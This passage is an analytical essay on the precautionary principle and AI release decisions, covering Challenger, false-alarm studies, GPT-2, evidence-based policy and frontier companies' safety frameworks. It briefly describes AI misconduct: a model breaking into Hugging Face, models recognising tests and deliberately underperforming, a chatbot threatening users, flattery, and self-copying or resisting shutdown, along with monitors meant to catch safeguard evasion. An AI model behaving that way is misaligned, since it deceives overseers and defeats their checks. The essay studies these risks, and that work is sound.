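Sunstein mainly objects to strong versions of the principle, which require regulation for any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation carries possible risks too. If a developer releases a model that is good at finding software flaws, criminals might use it to break into hospitals, but if it withholds the model, hospitals might not find their flaws before criminals do. A rule that forbids every action with a possible risk would therefore forbid both releasing the model and withholding it.

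American food regulators faced this problem in the late 1970s, when they considered banning nitrites in bacon. Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that these preservatives can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body, but also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. Instead of banning nitrites, the regulators required producers to use less of them and to add a form of vitamin C, or a similar chemical, that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the cancer-causing chemicals. Anthropic took a similar middle course when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a few cybersecurity partners. Middle courses don't refute Sunstein, because each still carries some risk and his strong version of the principle would forbid it too. But they do suggest that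 that version is too crude to be what any sensible regulator means by precaution.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replies by limiting when the rule applies. His version uses maximin, a rule that compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is absurdly timid as a general rule. If one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, even if there is a 99% chance that the second would pay 15. Gardiner therefore borrows conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and would use maximin only when all four hold:

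1. The decision-makers cannot know the probabilities, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

All four conditions could hold for a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that gives useful help with dangerous biology. Nobody can put a reliable probability on a pandemic, a pandemic would be unacceptable, and tests show that the danger is realistic. The developer can still offer the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access, so it may care little about the extra benefits of publication. Researchers who want to study or modify the weights would disagree that those benefits matter little.

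Gardiner answers the charge that precaution contradicts itself, but only by restricting the principle so much that it no longer applies to most cases. The second condition fails whenever a model offers large benefits that people can't get more safely, as it might in medicine. If withholding a model could also lead to a catastrophe, every option may have an unacceptable outcome, and maximin is then little help in choosing between them.

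Cautious people can also disagree about which option is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that might be saved by adding iron acetate, which would harm animals that drink the water. Scientists hold three opinions about what would happen. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the results are:

| | Only the treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
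|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. Minimax regret, another cautious rule, compares how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice available in the same situation. That gap is at most 5 points for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, so this rule favours adding it. A developer faces the same kind of choice when a hurried fix might repair a misbehaving model or make it worse, and telling the developer to be careful won't settle whether to apply the fix.

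The philosopher Daniel Steel keeps the principle general but requires the harm, the evidence and the precaution to fit one another. His first requirement is consistency: a version of the principle must not recommend both for and against the same precaution. His second is efficiency, which means choosing the least burdensome precaution that passes the consistency test. On Steel's account, a developer would find the right version by choosing a safety target and then setting the weakest evidence requirement that gives consistent advice.

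Suppose the developer of the power-grid model wants to avoid contributing to a blackout. If it forbids itself any action that could conceivably lead to one, it can neither release the model, because an attacker might use it, nor withhold it, because a utility might have used it to find a flaw in time. So the developer raises its standard of evidence and counts only dangers supported by test results. Its tests show that the model can carry out most of an attack, but it has no results showing that utilities need the model. The rule now forbids an unrestricted release and allows withholding. If vetting customers would meet the target, efficiency favours that over withholding the model from everyone.

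This is the better reply, because it applies to ordinary harms as well as catastrophes and gives the developer a way to adjust a rule that contradicts itself. It does not set a safety target, though, and a company with a product to sell may choose a low one. It also does not settle the matter when the evidence is equally good on both sides. If tests showed that the model could attack a power grid and that utilities badly needed it, and vetting customers would not help, the developer would have to compare the size of the two risks, which is the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that many people had hoped the precautionary principle would let them avoid.

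### Challenger and the burden of proof

When evidence is inconclusive, the decision often depends on who has to prove what. The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-known example. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared the cold would make the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints too stiff to keep hot gas in. They wanted NASA to wait until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest at which a shuttle had flown.

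Their data were poor. The coldest flight so far had the worst leak of hot gas past a seal, but gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and NASA's managers pressed them on this. Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

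Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission investigating the accident that his side had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Usually, the contractor had to show that its rocket was ready to fly. Both sides had the same incomplete data, but reversing the rule turned the gaps from a reason to wait into a reason to launch. Waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm compared with losing a shuttle and its crew.

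The engineers could have made a stronger case with information they already had. They had concentrated on flights with damaged seals, where the effect of temperature was hard to see. The commission added the flights without damage and found heat damage to the seals on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above. As with doctors' hunches, judging how well the sign predicted trouble required including the cases where nothing went wrong. But the engineers had only a few hours to prepare, which is a good reason not to put the burden of proof on people who raise a doubt late.

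The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote a detailed history of the decision, did not think anyone had set out to reverse the rule. NASA's managers always challenged contractors' arguments, which were normally for launching. That night Thiokol argued against launching, and the same tough questioning made the launch harder to stop. An AI company could make this mistake without bad intentions. In April 2025, GPT-4o's uneasy testers were in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers.

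When the burden is on those who want to proceed, they have to show safety to some stated standard. Requiring certainty would have kept every shuttle on the ground. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri to share the burden. Those who want a restriction would offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and those who want to proceed would then have to supply information about the activity. This gives companies a reason to investigate their products, which a rule of "safe until proven otherwise" discourages.

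At an AI developer, a tester could meet the first part by naming a possible harm and a way the model might cause it. The launch team would then have to respond with tests, and a lack of results would count against launching. A tester who could name neither would still be entitled to get help finding out what was wrong.

### How often is precaution a false alarm?

Critics of the precautionary principle often argue that it leads governments to regulate harmless things. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for examples, and Hansen and Tickner later updated the work for the European Environment Agency. They collected 88 alleged false alarms. To count as genuine, a case had to involve actual regulation and at least "high confidence" among scientists,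 defined as 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Their full list divides as follows:

| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 |
| Nobody regulated the supposed risk | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The action created or threatened to create another risk | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. The swine flu alarm began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and its arrival fitted three theories about when epidemics return, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme because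 of reports of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. By mid-December officials knew of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disease appeared to be several times more common among vaccinated people.

One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this, apparently because some members thought distributing the vaccine later would take too long. They may have been right, since in 1957 an epidemic had arrived before most of the vaccine was in use. Still, making a vaccine and injecting it into 200 million people are separate decisions, and the second needs much better evidence. A developer can separate its decisions in the same way, for instance by preparing to withdraw a model while still investigating.

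Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to the original study, Cox (2007) objects that the study labelled many highly uncertain risks "real". According to Cox, the researchers sometimes treated a statistical association as proof of a cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as the true value. The list of 28 "real" risks gives this objection some support, since it includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which the US Food and Drug Administration considers generally safe.

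The study counts an alarm as false only if scientists are confident that there was no danger, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who complains of overregulation. Among the 32 cases with a firm answer either way, one in eight was a false alarm. If all the unsettled risks turned out not to exist, and governments had regulated them all, the share would be 36 out of 64, or more than half. The researchers started with cases that critics had chosen, so neither figure is the error rate of precaution in general.

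The study also leaves out false alarms that did harm without any regulation. It classes the mistaken fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism as an "unregulated alarm", although that fear led many British parents not to vaccinate their children. Alarms at AI companies would mostly fall into this category too, since the companies usually act without an order from a regulator. So the study is good reason to doubt that precaution is usually a mistake, but a developer can't use it to estimate how many of its own alarms will be false.

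### GPT-2

OpenAI may have raised a false alarm in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse or to impersonate others, so it published only a version less than a tenth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduates of Brown University had published their own copy.

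Many researchers thought the caution over GPT-2 was excessive, and some called it a publicity stunt. The full model has since been public without causing any known disaster, so the danger from GPT-2 itself seems to have been small. The fears about the technology were better founded, because later models wrote much more convincing text and people used them for spam and propaganda.

If this was a false alarm, it did little harm. Outside researchers had to wait nine months to examine the full model, and OpenAI may have made people more sceptical of its next warning. In return, the company had time to look for misuse of the smaller versions. Randall favours this kind of remedy because it provides some protection while producing evidence. The delay was also reversible, unlike publication. The evidence from the smaller versions was limited, though, because people who misuse a model rarely report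 it, and a small model may be useless for something a larger one can do.

### Should governments wait for evidence about AI?

Governments face the same problem as developers but have less information. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". That year Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should adopt highly committal policies only against risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, went further in their book *AI Snake Oil*, writing that estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them against.

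Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is skewed. Developers choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a public report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Subtle harms are hard to measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. Casper and colleagues also quote advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw may implicate the company in court.

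Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while the United States and the United Kingdom each had only one, a government AI institute.

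The distinction is sound, like the one between detaining a ship for a survey and keeping it in port. Some of their other arguments are weaker. They compare recent calls for evidence with those of the tobacco industry's defenders, quoting a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that the demand is always wrong. They also point out that five of the 17 researchers had commercial ties that their article did not disclose. Readers should know that, but it doesn't refute the article.

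Nobody has data on AI catastrophes, as Narayanan and Kapoor rightly say. But the Council also had no figures on how often resistance would spread from farms to patients, and the court in *Pfizer* still let it act because scientists had tested the route. Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep existing rules until we understand the marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of other computer systems. That is worth knowing, but developers hold much of the evidence, and a government could wait a very long time for it if nobody requires them to share it.

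The second *International AI Safety Report* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The two camps now agree more on how to respond. In a new version of their argument, published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and colleagues say that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. Narayanan and Kapoor also support policies that reduce uncertainty, such as incident reporting.

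Industry objects to the 15 measures on two grounds. The first is the burden, which Casper and colleagues describe as far lighter than that of substantive rules. They are right about registering a model, which is mostly paperwork, but an independent assessment can take experts weeks. The second is that the reports may later be used to justify tougher rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, and that a democracy should not need protection from information about the products it uses.

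That reply is convincing, but the line between process and substance is less clear than they suggest. A law that requires an outside assessment before release is a process rule if the assessment takes a week. If it takes six months, or nobody yet knows how to run the tests, the same law keeps the model off the market, and a developer could fairly ask for the stronger evidence that a ban requires.

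## What evidence triggers action under the companies' safety frameworks?

Developers can decide how much evidence is enough without waiting for a law, and many have published safety frameworks that list the dangers they look for and promise action if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework by December 2025, nine of which used capability thresholds. Some companies promise to act on the dangers they list well before anyone has proof, but they promise much less when a tester raises a worry that isn't on the list.

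### From a named risk to a required safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example of how the parts fit together. OpenAI starts by choosing which risks to track. It has chosen three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A risk must meet five criteria to get on the list:

1. Plausible: someone can describe how a model would lead to the harm.
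2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the danger.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm in the same way, or on the same scale, with the tools available before advanced AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or there would be no feasible way to repair it.

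OpenAI describes two capability thresholds for each risk. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can use suitable tools to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only the goal.

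OpenAI runs automated tests often and checks them with slower, deeper studies. If a model reaches the High level, the company must have strong security during development and safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough, which it had not done when it published the framework.

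The first criterion requires that a specific harm be foreseeable. Google DeepMind also requires this, and bases its thresholds on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. The fifth criterion excludes most slow harms, which people who judge risk by dread also tend to overlook.

### Computing power, capability and risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguished three things a threshold can measure.

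One trigger is the computing power used to train a model. A developer knows this figure before training starts, and nobody can dispute it afterwards. But it is a poor guide to danger, and has become worse. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before. Computing power is therefore most useful for deciding which models to test.

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, and a risk threshold sets a limit on how likely a given harm may be. Aviation regulators use risk thresholds, such as expecting a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues recommended that AI developers set an acceptable level of risk, work out which capabilities would push risk above it, and base their decisions mainly on those capabilities. They thought estimates of AI risk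 were still too unreliable to use directly, but that companies should rely on them more as the estimates improved.

A developer can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 groups a year would attempt a deadly biological attack, and the developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model helps one of them succeed. Each group's chance of success with the model's help can then be no more than about 1 in 200,000. The capability threshold is the amount of help that would push a group's chance above that. The calculation is easy, but no test of a model can detect that a group's chance has risen from 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 100,000. This is the best argument for capability thresholds, which at least describe something people can test.

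The companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds without first saying how much risk is acceptable. Some of these thresholds combine capability and risk. Google DeepMind's first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as METR quotes it, concerns help that leads to additional "expected harm at severe scale". Determining whether a model has reached that threshold requires estimating a risk.

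### Four frameworks side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI still uses the second version of its framework, from April 2025, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is also in its second version. The table uses version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
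| Example of a threshold | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided | The model gives groups with low to medium resources enough help with such weapons to add expected harm at severe scale | Releasing the model could "substantially contribute" to a listed route to catastrophe |
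| Evidence that counts | Test results and expert judgement, brought together in risk reports | Automated tests, deeper studies and expert advice | Early-warning tests, then analysis by internal and outside experts | Tests, attempts by experts to misuse the model, and comparison with similar models |
| Early warning or margin | Before 2026, ordinary safeguards were enough only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold | A preset test score that suggests the threshold may be near | An alert level below the threshold | Progress in related skills triggers further tests |
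| Required action | Keep strong safeguards against these weapons; explain the remaining risk in public | Halt development until good enough safeguards exist | Make a response plan, and a case for safety before general release | Release only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety and compliance councils | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

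The thresholds are less exact than they sound because they depend largely on the words "significantly", "substantially" and "meaningfully", which each company interprets for itself. OpenAI's leaders may reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, although a committee of the board oversees their decisions. At Meta, one executive can approve a release. Outsiders have trouble finding out even who does the assessments. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

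Small changes in wording can also change a threshold substantially. In the first version of Meta's framework, a model reached the Critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Meta said it would then stop development if it could not reduce the risk. In the second version, a model is also Critical if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, a much easier condition to meet. But the required action is now "develop with mitigations", and Meta may continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The security measures at the Critical level apply only as far as they are "commercially practicable".

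### Early warnings and safety margins

A developer that waits for a model to reach a dangerous level may find out too late, because models improve between tests. Suppose a test scores hacking ability from 0 to 100, a score of 60 is dangerous, and models gain up to 15 points before the next test. The alarm should then go off at 45:

alert level = dangerous level − largest gain expected before the next test

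The developer's tests may also understate what the model can do. If better instructions or tools could add another 10 points to its score, the alert level should be lowered to 35. Each reduction gives the developer more time but produces more false alarms.

Google DeepMind's alert levels follow this logic. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the real threshold and draws up a response. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, measured the margin in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic planned to test again after every fourfold increase and aimed for its tests to give warning at least a sixfold increase before the threshold. This was a sensible use of computing power because it set the schedule for testing and was not treated as a measure of danger. It would work less well today, because a model can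 improve a great deal after its main training.

Meta looks for warning signs in the skills a catastrophe would require. For instance, once a model codes well enough, Meta would typically test whether it is dangerous at hacking. Meta also promises a preliminary assessment before it tries a more capable model on a small share of its users. This matters because such a trial is already a small release, as with OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o.

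The "cannot rule out" standard creates a different sort of margin by changing what happens when test results are unclear. Under the second series of its policy, Anthropic could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if staff made a positive case that the model was far enough below the thresholds. If the tests were inconclusive, staff could not make that case, and Anthropic had to use stronger safeguards. OpenAI words its thresholds as things a model "can" do, which seems to assume that the answer will be known. But in August 2026 it acted on a finding that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for its Astra model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* attributed the finding to test results "in addition to expert assessments".

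Expert judgement can trigger action at both OpenAI and Anthropic. At Anthropic, a staff survey helped to settle whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold for AI research. A risk must be specifically foreseeable to get on a company's list, but the thresholds are precautionary in practice, because once a risk is listed the company may act on evidence well short of proof.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

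Anthropic made the most demanding promise in any of the early frameworks. In 2023 it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, and to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, points out that Anthropic later dropped the promise about its finances. This was a loss, because none of the other four frameworks the paper reviews had ever contained such a promise.

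In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its general commitment to pause when it introduced version 3.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a roadmap of safety goals and a series of risk reports, some of which outside experts review. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic kept a narrower promise, which Time magazine summarised as a commitment to delay development if the company's leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

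Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also said its thresholds had turned out to be less clear than it had hoped. Some models had come so close to a threshold that Anthropic could no longer show they were below it, but nobody could show they were above it either. It had added safeguards in such cases, but found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading others to act.

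Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Under the old policy, a model that reached a threshold could have triggered a halt in development. Without such a threshold, the danger might rise a little with each model without ever requiring anyone to stop.

Painter's worry seems right, and the new conditions add to it. The old trigger depended on evidence about the model, but the new one also depends on whether rivals are close behind. That has no bearing on how dangerous the model is, and the people who decide have an obvious interest in thinking that rivals are close. A suspicion of the same strength could therefore oblige Anthropic to delay only if it was leading at the time.

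It is less clear how much protection the old promise to pause gave, because it had an exception for competition that was always likely to weaken it most when competition was strong. The second series of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided Anthropic publicly acknowledged the risk. OpenAI has a similar clause. When the clause appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a comparable one. OpenAI attached conditions, including that its safeguards remain better than the rival's.

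The risk reports may prove better than thresholds at addressing vague worries. A threshold covers only whether a model has a particular ability, so it gives people no way to record doubts about anything else. A report on overall risk can include those doubts, and an outside reviewer can ask why any are missing. But a report only obliges the company to explain itself, which is a weaker duty than having to stop.

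### OpenAI's promised revision

After its agents broke into Hugging Face and its tests of Astra alarmed it, OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it would "evolve" its safety framework to cover training as well as release and to better suit future models (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

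OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its safety framework by early December, and its thresholds are still those of April 2025. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. It called for developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards the company uses from training to release. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed a starting point for shared industry safety standards.

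One rule OpenAI announced in August is stricter than anything in the framework. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that examine what the model has been doing. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

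This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue and gives them half an hour to meet it. Thiokol's engineers wanted the burden placed the same way before the Challenger launch. The rule is practical for OpenAI because a pause stops only one activity, not the whole company. The monitoring is more demanding, since it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning, and all tests involving tools, on models at least as capable as its Sol model.

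The rule still has limits. OpenAI built the system to look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, so other kinds of harmful behaviour might never trigger an alert. A rule announced in a blog post is also easier to drop quietly than one in a framework, because nobody publishes a marked-up copy of the changes.

### How much can a clean test prove?

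Collman, Rogero and Brewer work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects artificial superintelligence to end in disaster if anyone builds it with today's understanding. They wrote in their own names about versions of five frameworks published up to March 2025. They mainly object that the companies treat what they have measured as everything the model can do. A test shows only the minimum a model can do, because someone with a better technique or more time may later get it to do more.

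Collman and colleagues insert the words that they think companies left out. They add "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that its basic safeguards were appropriate for all its current models. They insert "we assess to" in Google DeepMind's promise of measures for models that pose severe risks. The additions show that each framework depends on the company's own assessment. If a company wrongly judges a dangerous model to be safe, its framework triggers no action.

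The size of the gap depends on how good the test is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and the test would detect the ability 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. Now suppose the model can recognise the test and deliberately do badly, so that the test detects the ability only 40% of the time. A clean result would look the same in a report, but it would lower the chance only to about 6%, which is perhaps too high for a weapon that could kill thousands.

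OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports the criticism. Its monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but misjudged which work that was. No threshold could correct this mistake, because OpenAI used its own estimate of the risk to decide where to look.

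The newer frameworks partly address the risk that tests underestimate a model's abilities. OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance as an area for research, and says it will either find a way around the problem or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability. Meta assesses models before adding safeguards, with the tools that users would have, to estimate the most they could do. It also admits in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat. These estimates could still be too low. Meta can try hard to get the best out of a model and still miss a technique that someone discovers a month after release.

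Collman and colleagues also want developers to estimate the total risk numerically, including risks nobody has thought of, and to stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. They say that even a guess is better than no estimate, because others can criticise it. This is persuasive for risks already identified, where a developer has test results to start from. A figure for unknown risks would reflect little more than someone's general outlook, and a company under pressure to release could easily defend a low one. But they are right that leaving unknown risks out of a decision has the same effect as estimating them at zero.

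### Worries that are not on the list

OpenAI published its current framework nine days before it began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. The framework would not have stopped the update even if OpenAI had applied it perfectly. OpenAI could have explained how flattery harms people and built a test for it, but the likely harm was far below thousands of deaths, and the company could reverse the update within days, as it did. OpenAI leaves problems like this to its other safety work, and Meta likewise has separate processes for harms that develop gradually or that it could partly repair.

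A company has good reason to keep its list of tracked risks short, because a team that tracks 50 risks will probably track each of them badly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. But a serious risk can still fail one of the criteria for tracking. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion, with a Critical level for a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. The 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would address it through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by watching for violations after release.

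Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to handle many aspects of persuasion, but said this did not excuse OpenAI from tracking the extreme cases. He wanted developers to evaluate risks "long before they become problems", which he considered the whole point of preparing. This seems right, because terms of service bind customers and do not stop a model from manipulating people when no customer has asked it to. The companies also disagree on this, since Google DeepMind has thresholds for harmful manipulation. OpenAI has since included risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control in its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with AI laws.

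Companies can add dangers to the list later. OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories" for dangers that it can't yet measure or that would mainly weaken its safeguards. These include a model's ability to work for long periods without direction and to copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group periodically reviews what researchers have learned and can recommend changes. Meta holds workshops where experts look for new routes to catastrophe, then designs tests for any they find. Both processes are useful, but they take months and deal with kinds of danger, so a tester who has doubts about one model days before its launch needs a quicker answer.

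Meta partly avoids the need to name a specific harm. Its framework covers loss of control, and Meta concedes that many of the possible harms "may not be reasonably foreseeable", so it watches for failures of the controls themselves. In one of its scenarios, a model's performance in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use. In another, new abilities appear faster than staff can evaluate them. An engineer who noticed either could cite a listed concern without being able to say what disaster might follow. Meta's Critical level also mentions new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity it "cannot adequately characterize or bound". The sentence is badly tangled, but it seems to apply only to a model that would also make one of the catastrophes possible, though a generous reading would make ignorance of the risk a reason to stop in itself.

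None of this covers unease alone. Meta plans a confidential channel for staff to report breaches of its framework and any "specific and substantial danger" to the public from catastrophic risk, and it promises to protect those who report breaches in good faith. A sense that a model is slightly off is not specific enough to report there. OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches based on qualitative signals comes closer, but it is part of the company's ordinary launch process, not its safety framework.

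The companies can fairly reply that nobody can follow a vague rule or check whether someone else has. Meta says it chose its criteria so that it could put the framework into practice and make decisions based on evidence. A promise to pause whenever a model seems wrong would apply to nearly every model or to none, depending on who was asked, and an outsider couldn't tell whether the company had kept it.

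Precise thresholds have problems too. xAI's August 2025 framework required its models to be dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether they lie under pressure. Anyone with the test can check whether a model meets that limit, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. Microsoft instead chose thresholds described in words and, in a passage METR quotes, defended them as flexible while the science is young. That flexibility lets a company take account of a surprising result, but it also lets the company explain the result away.

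The reply also confuses the evidence with the rule. A vague feeling can trigger an exact duty. A hospital under Martha's Rule doesn't need to define worry, because all it has to do is review the patient when somebody calls. The oil industry does something similar with risks that an organisation had not formally expected. According to Collman and colleagues, when companies investigate accidents and near misses, they document each such risk, with either a plan to reduce it or a manager's signature accepting it.

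A developer could adopt the same procedure for unease. Any tester could record a concern before a launch, someone outside the launch team would have to investigate it by a fixed date, and a named manager would have to sign the result. An auditor could check the dates and signatures without knowing what "slightly off" meant. The auditor would find it harder to judge the quality of the investigation, and a company in a hurry could learn to close such concerns with little investigation.

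## What have developers done when they could not rule out a dangerous capability?

A developer that follows the "cannot rule out" standard acts on unclear test results about a listed danger without waiting for proof. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI did something similar with ChatGPT agent that July, and again with its Astra model in August 2026. Astra is the only one of the three whose developer later confirmed that the model had the suspected ability.

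### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, then its best model, with ordinary safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Sonnet 3.7 had improved somewhat on tests related to biological weapons, so the company decided to give its next, more advanced model stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), even if it could not yet show that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready early and expected to need time to improve them.

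A model needs ASL-3 safeguards if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave the example of a novice like Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, making a much more destructive weapon.

Anthropic's most direct test was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

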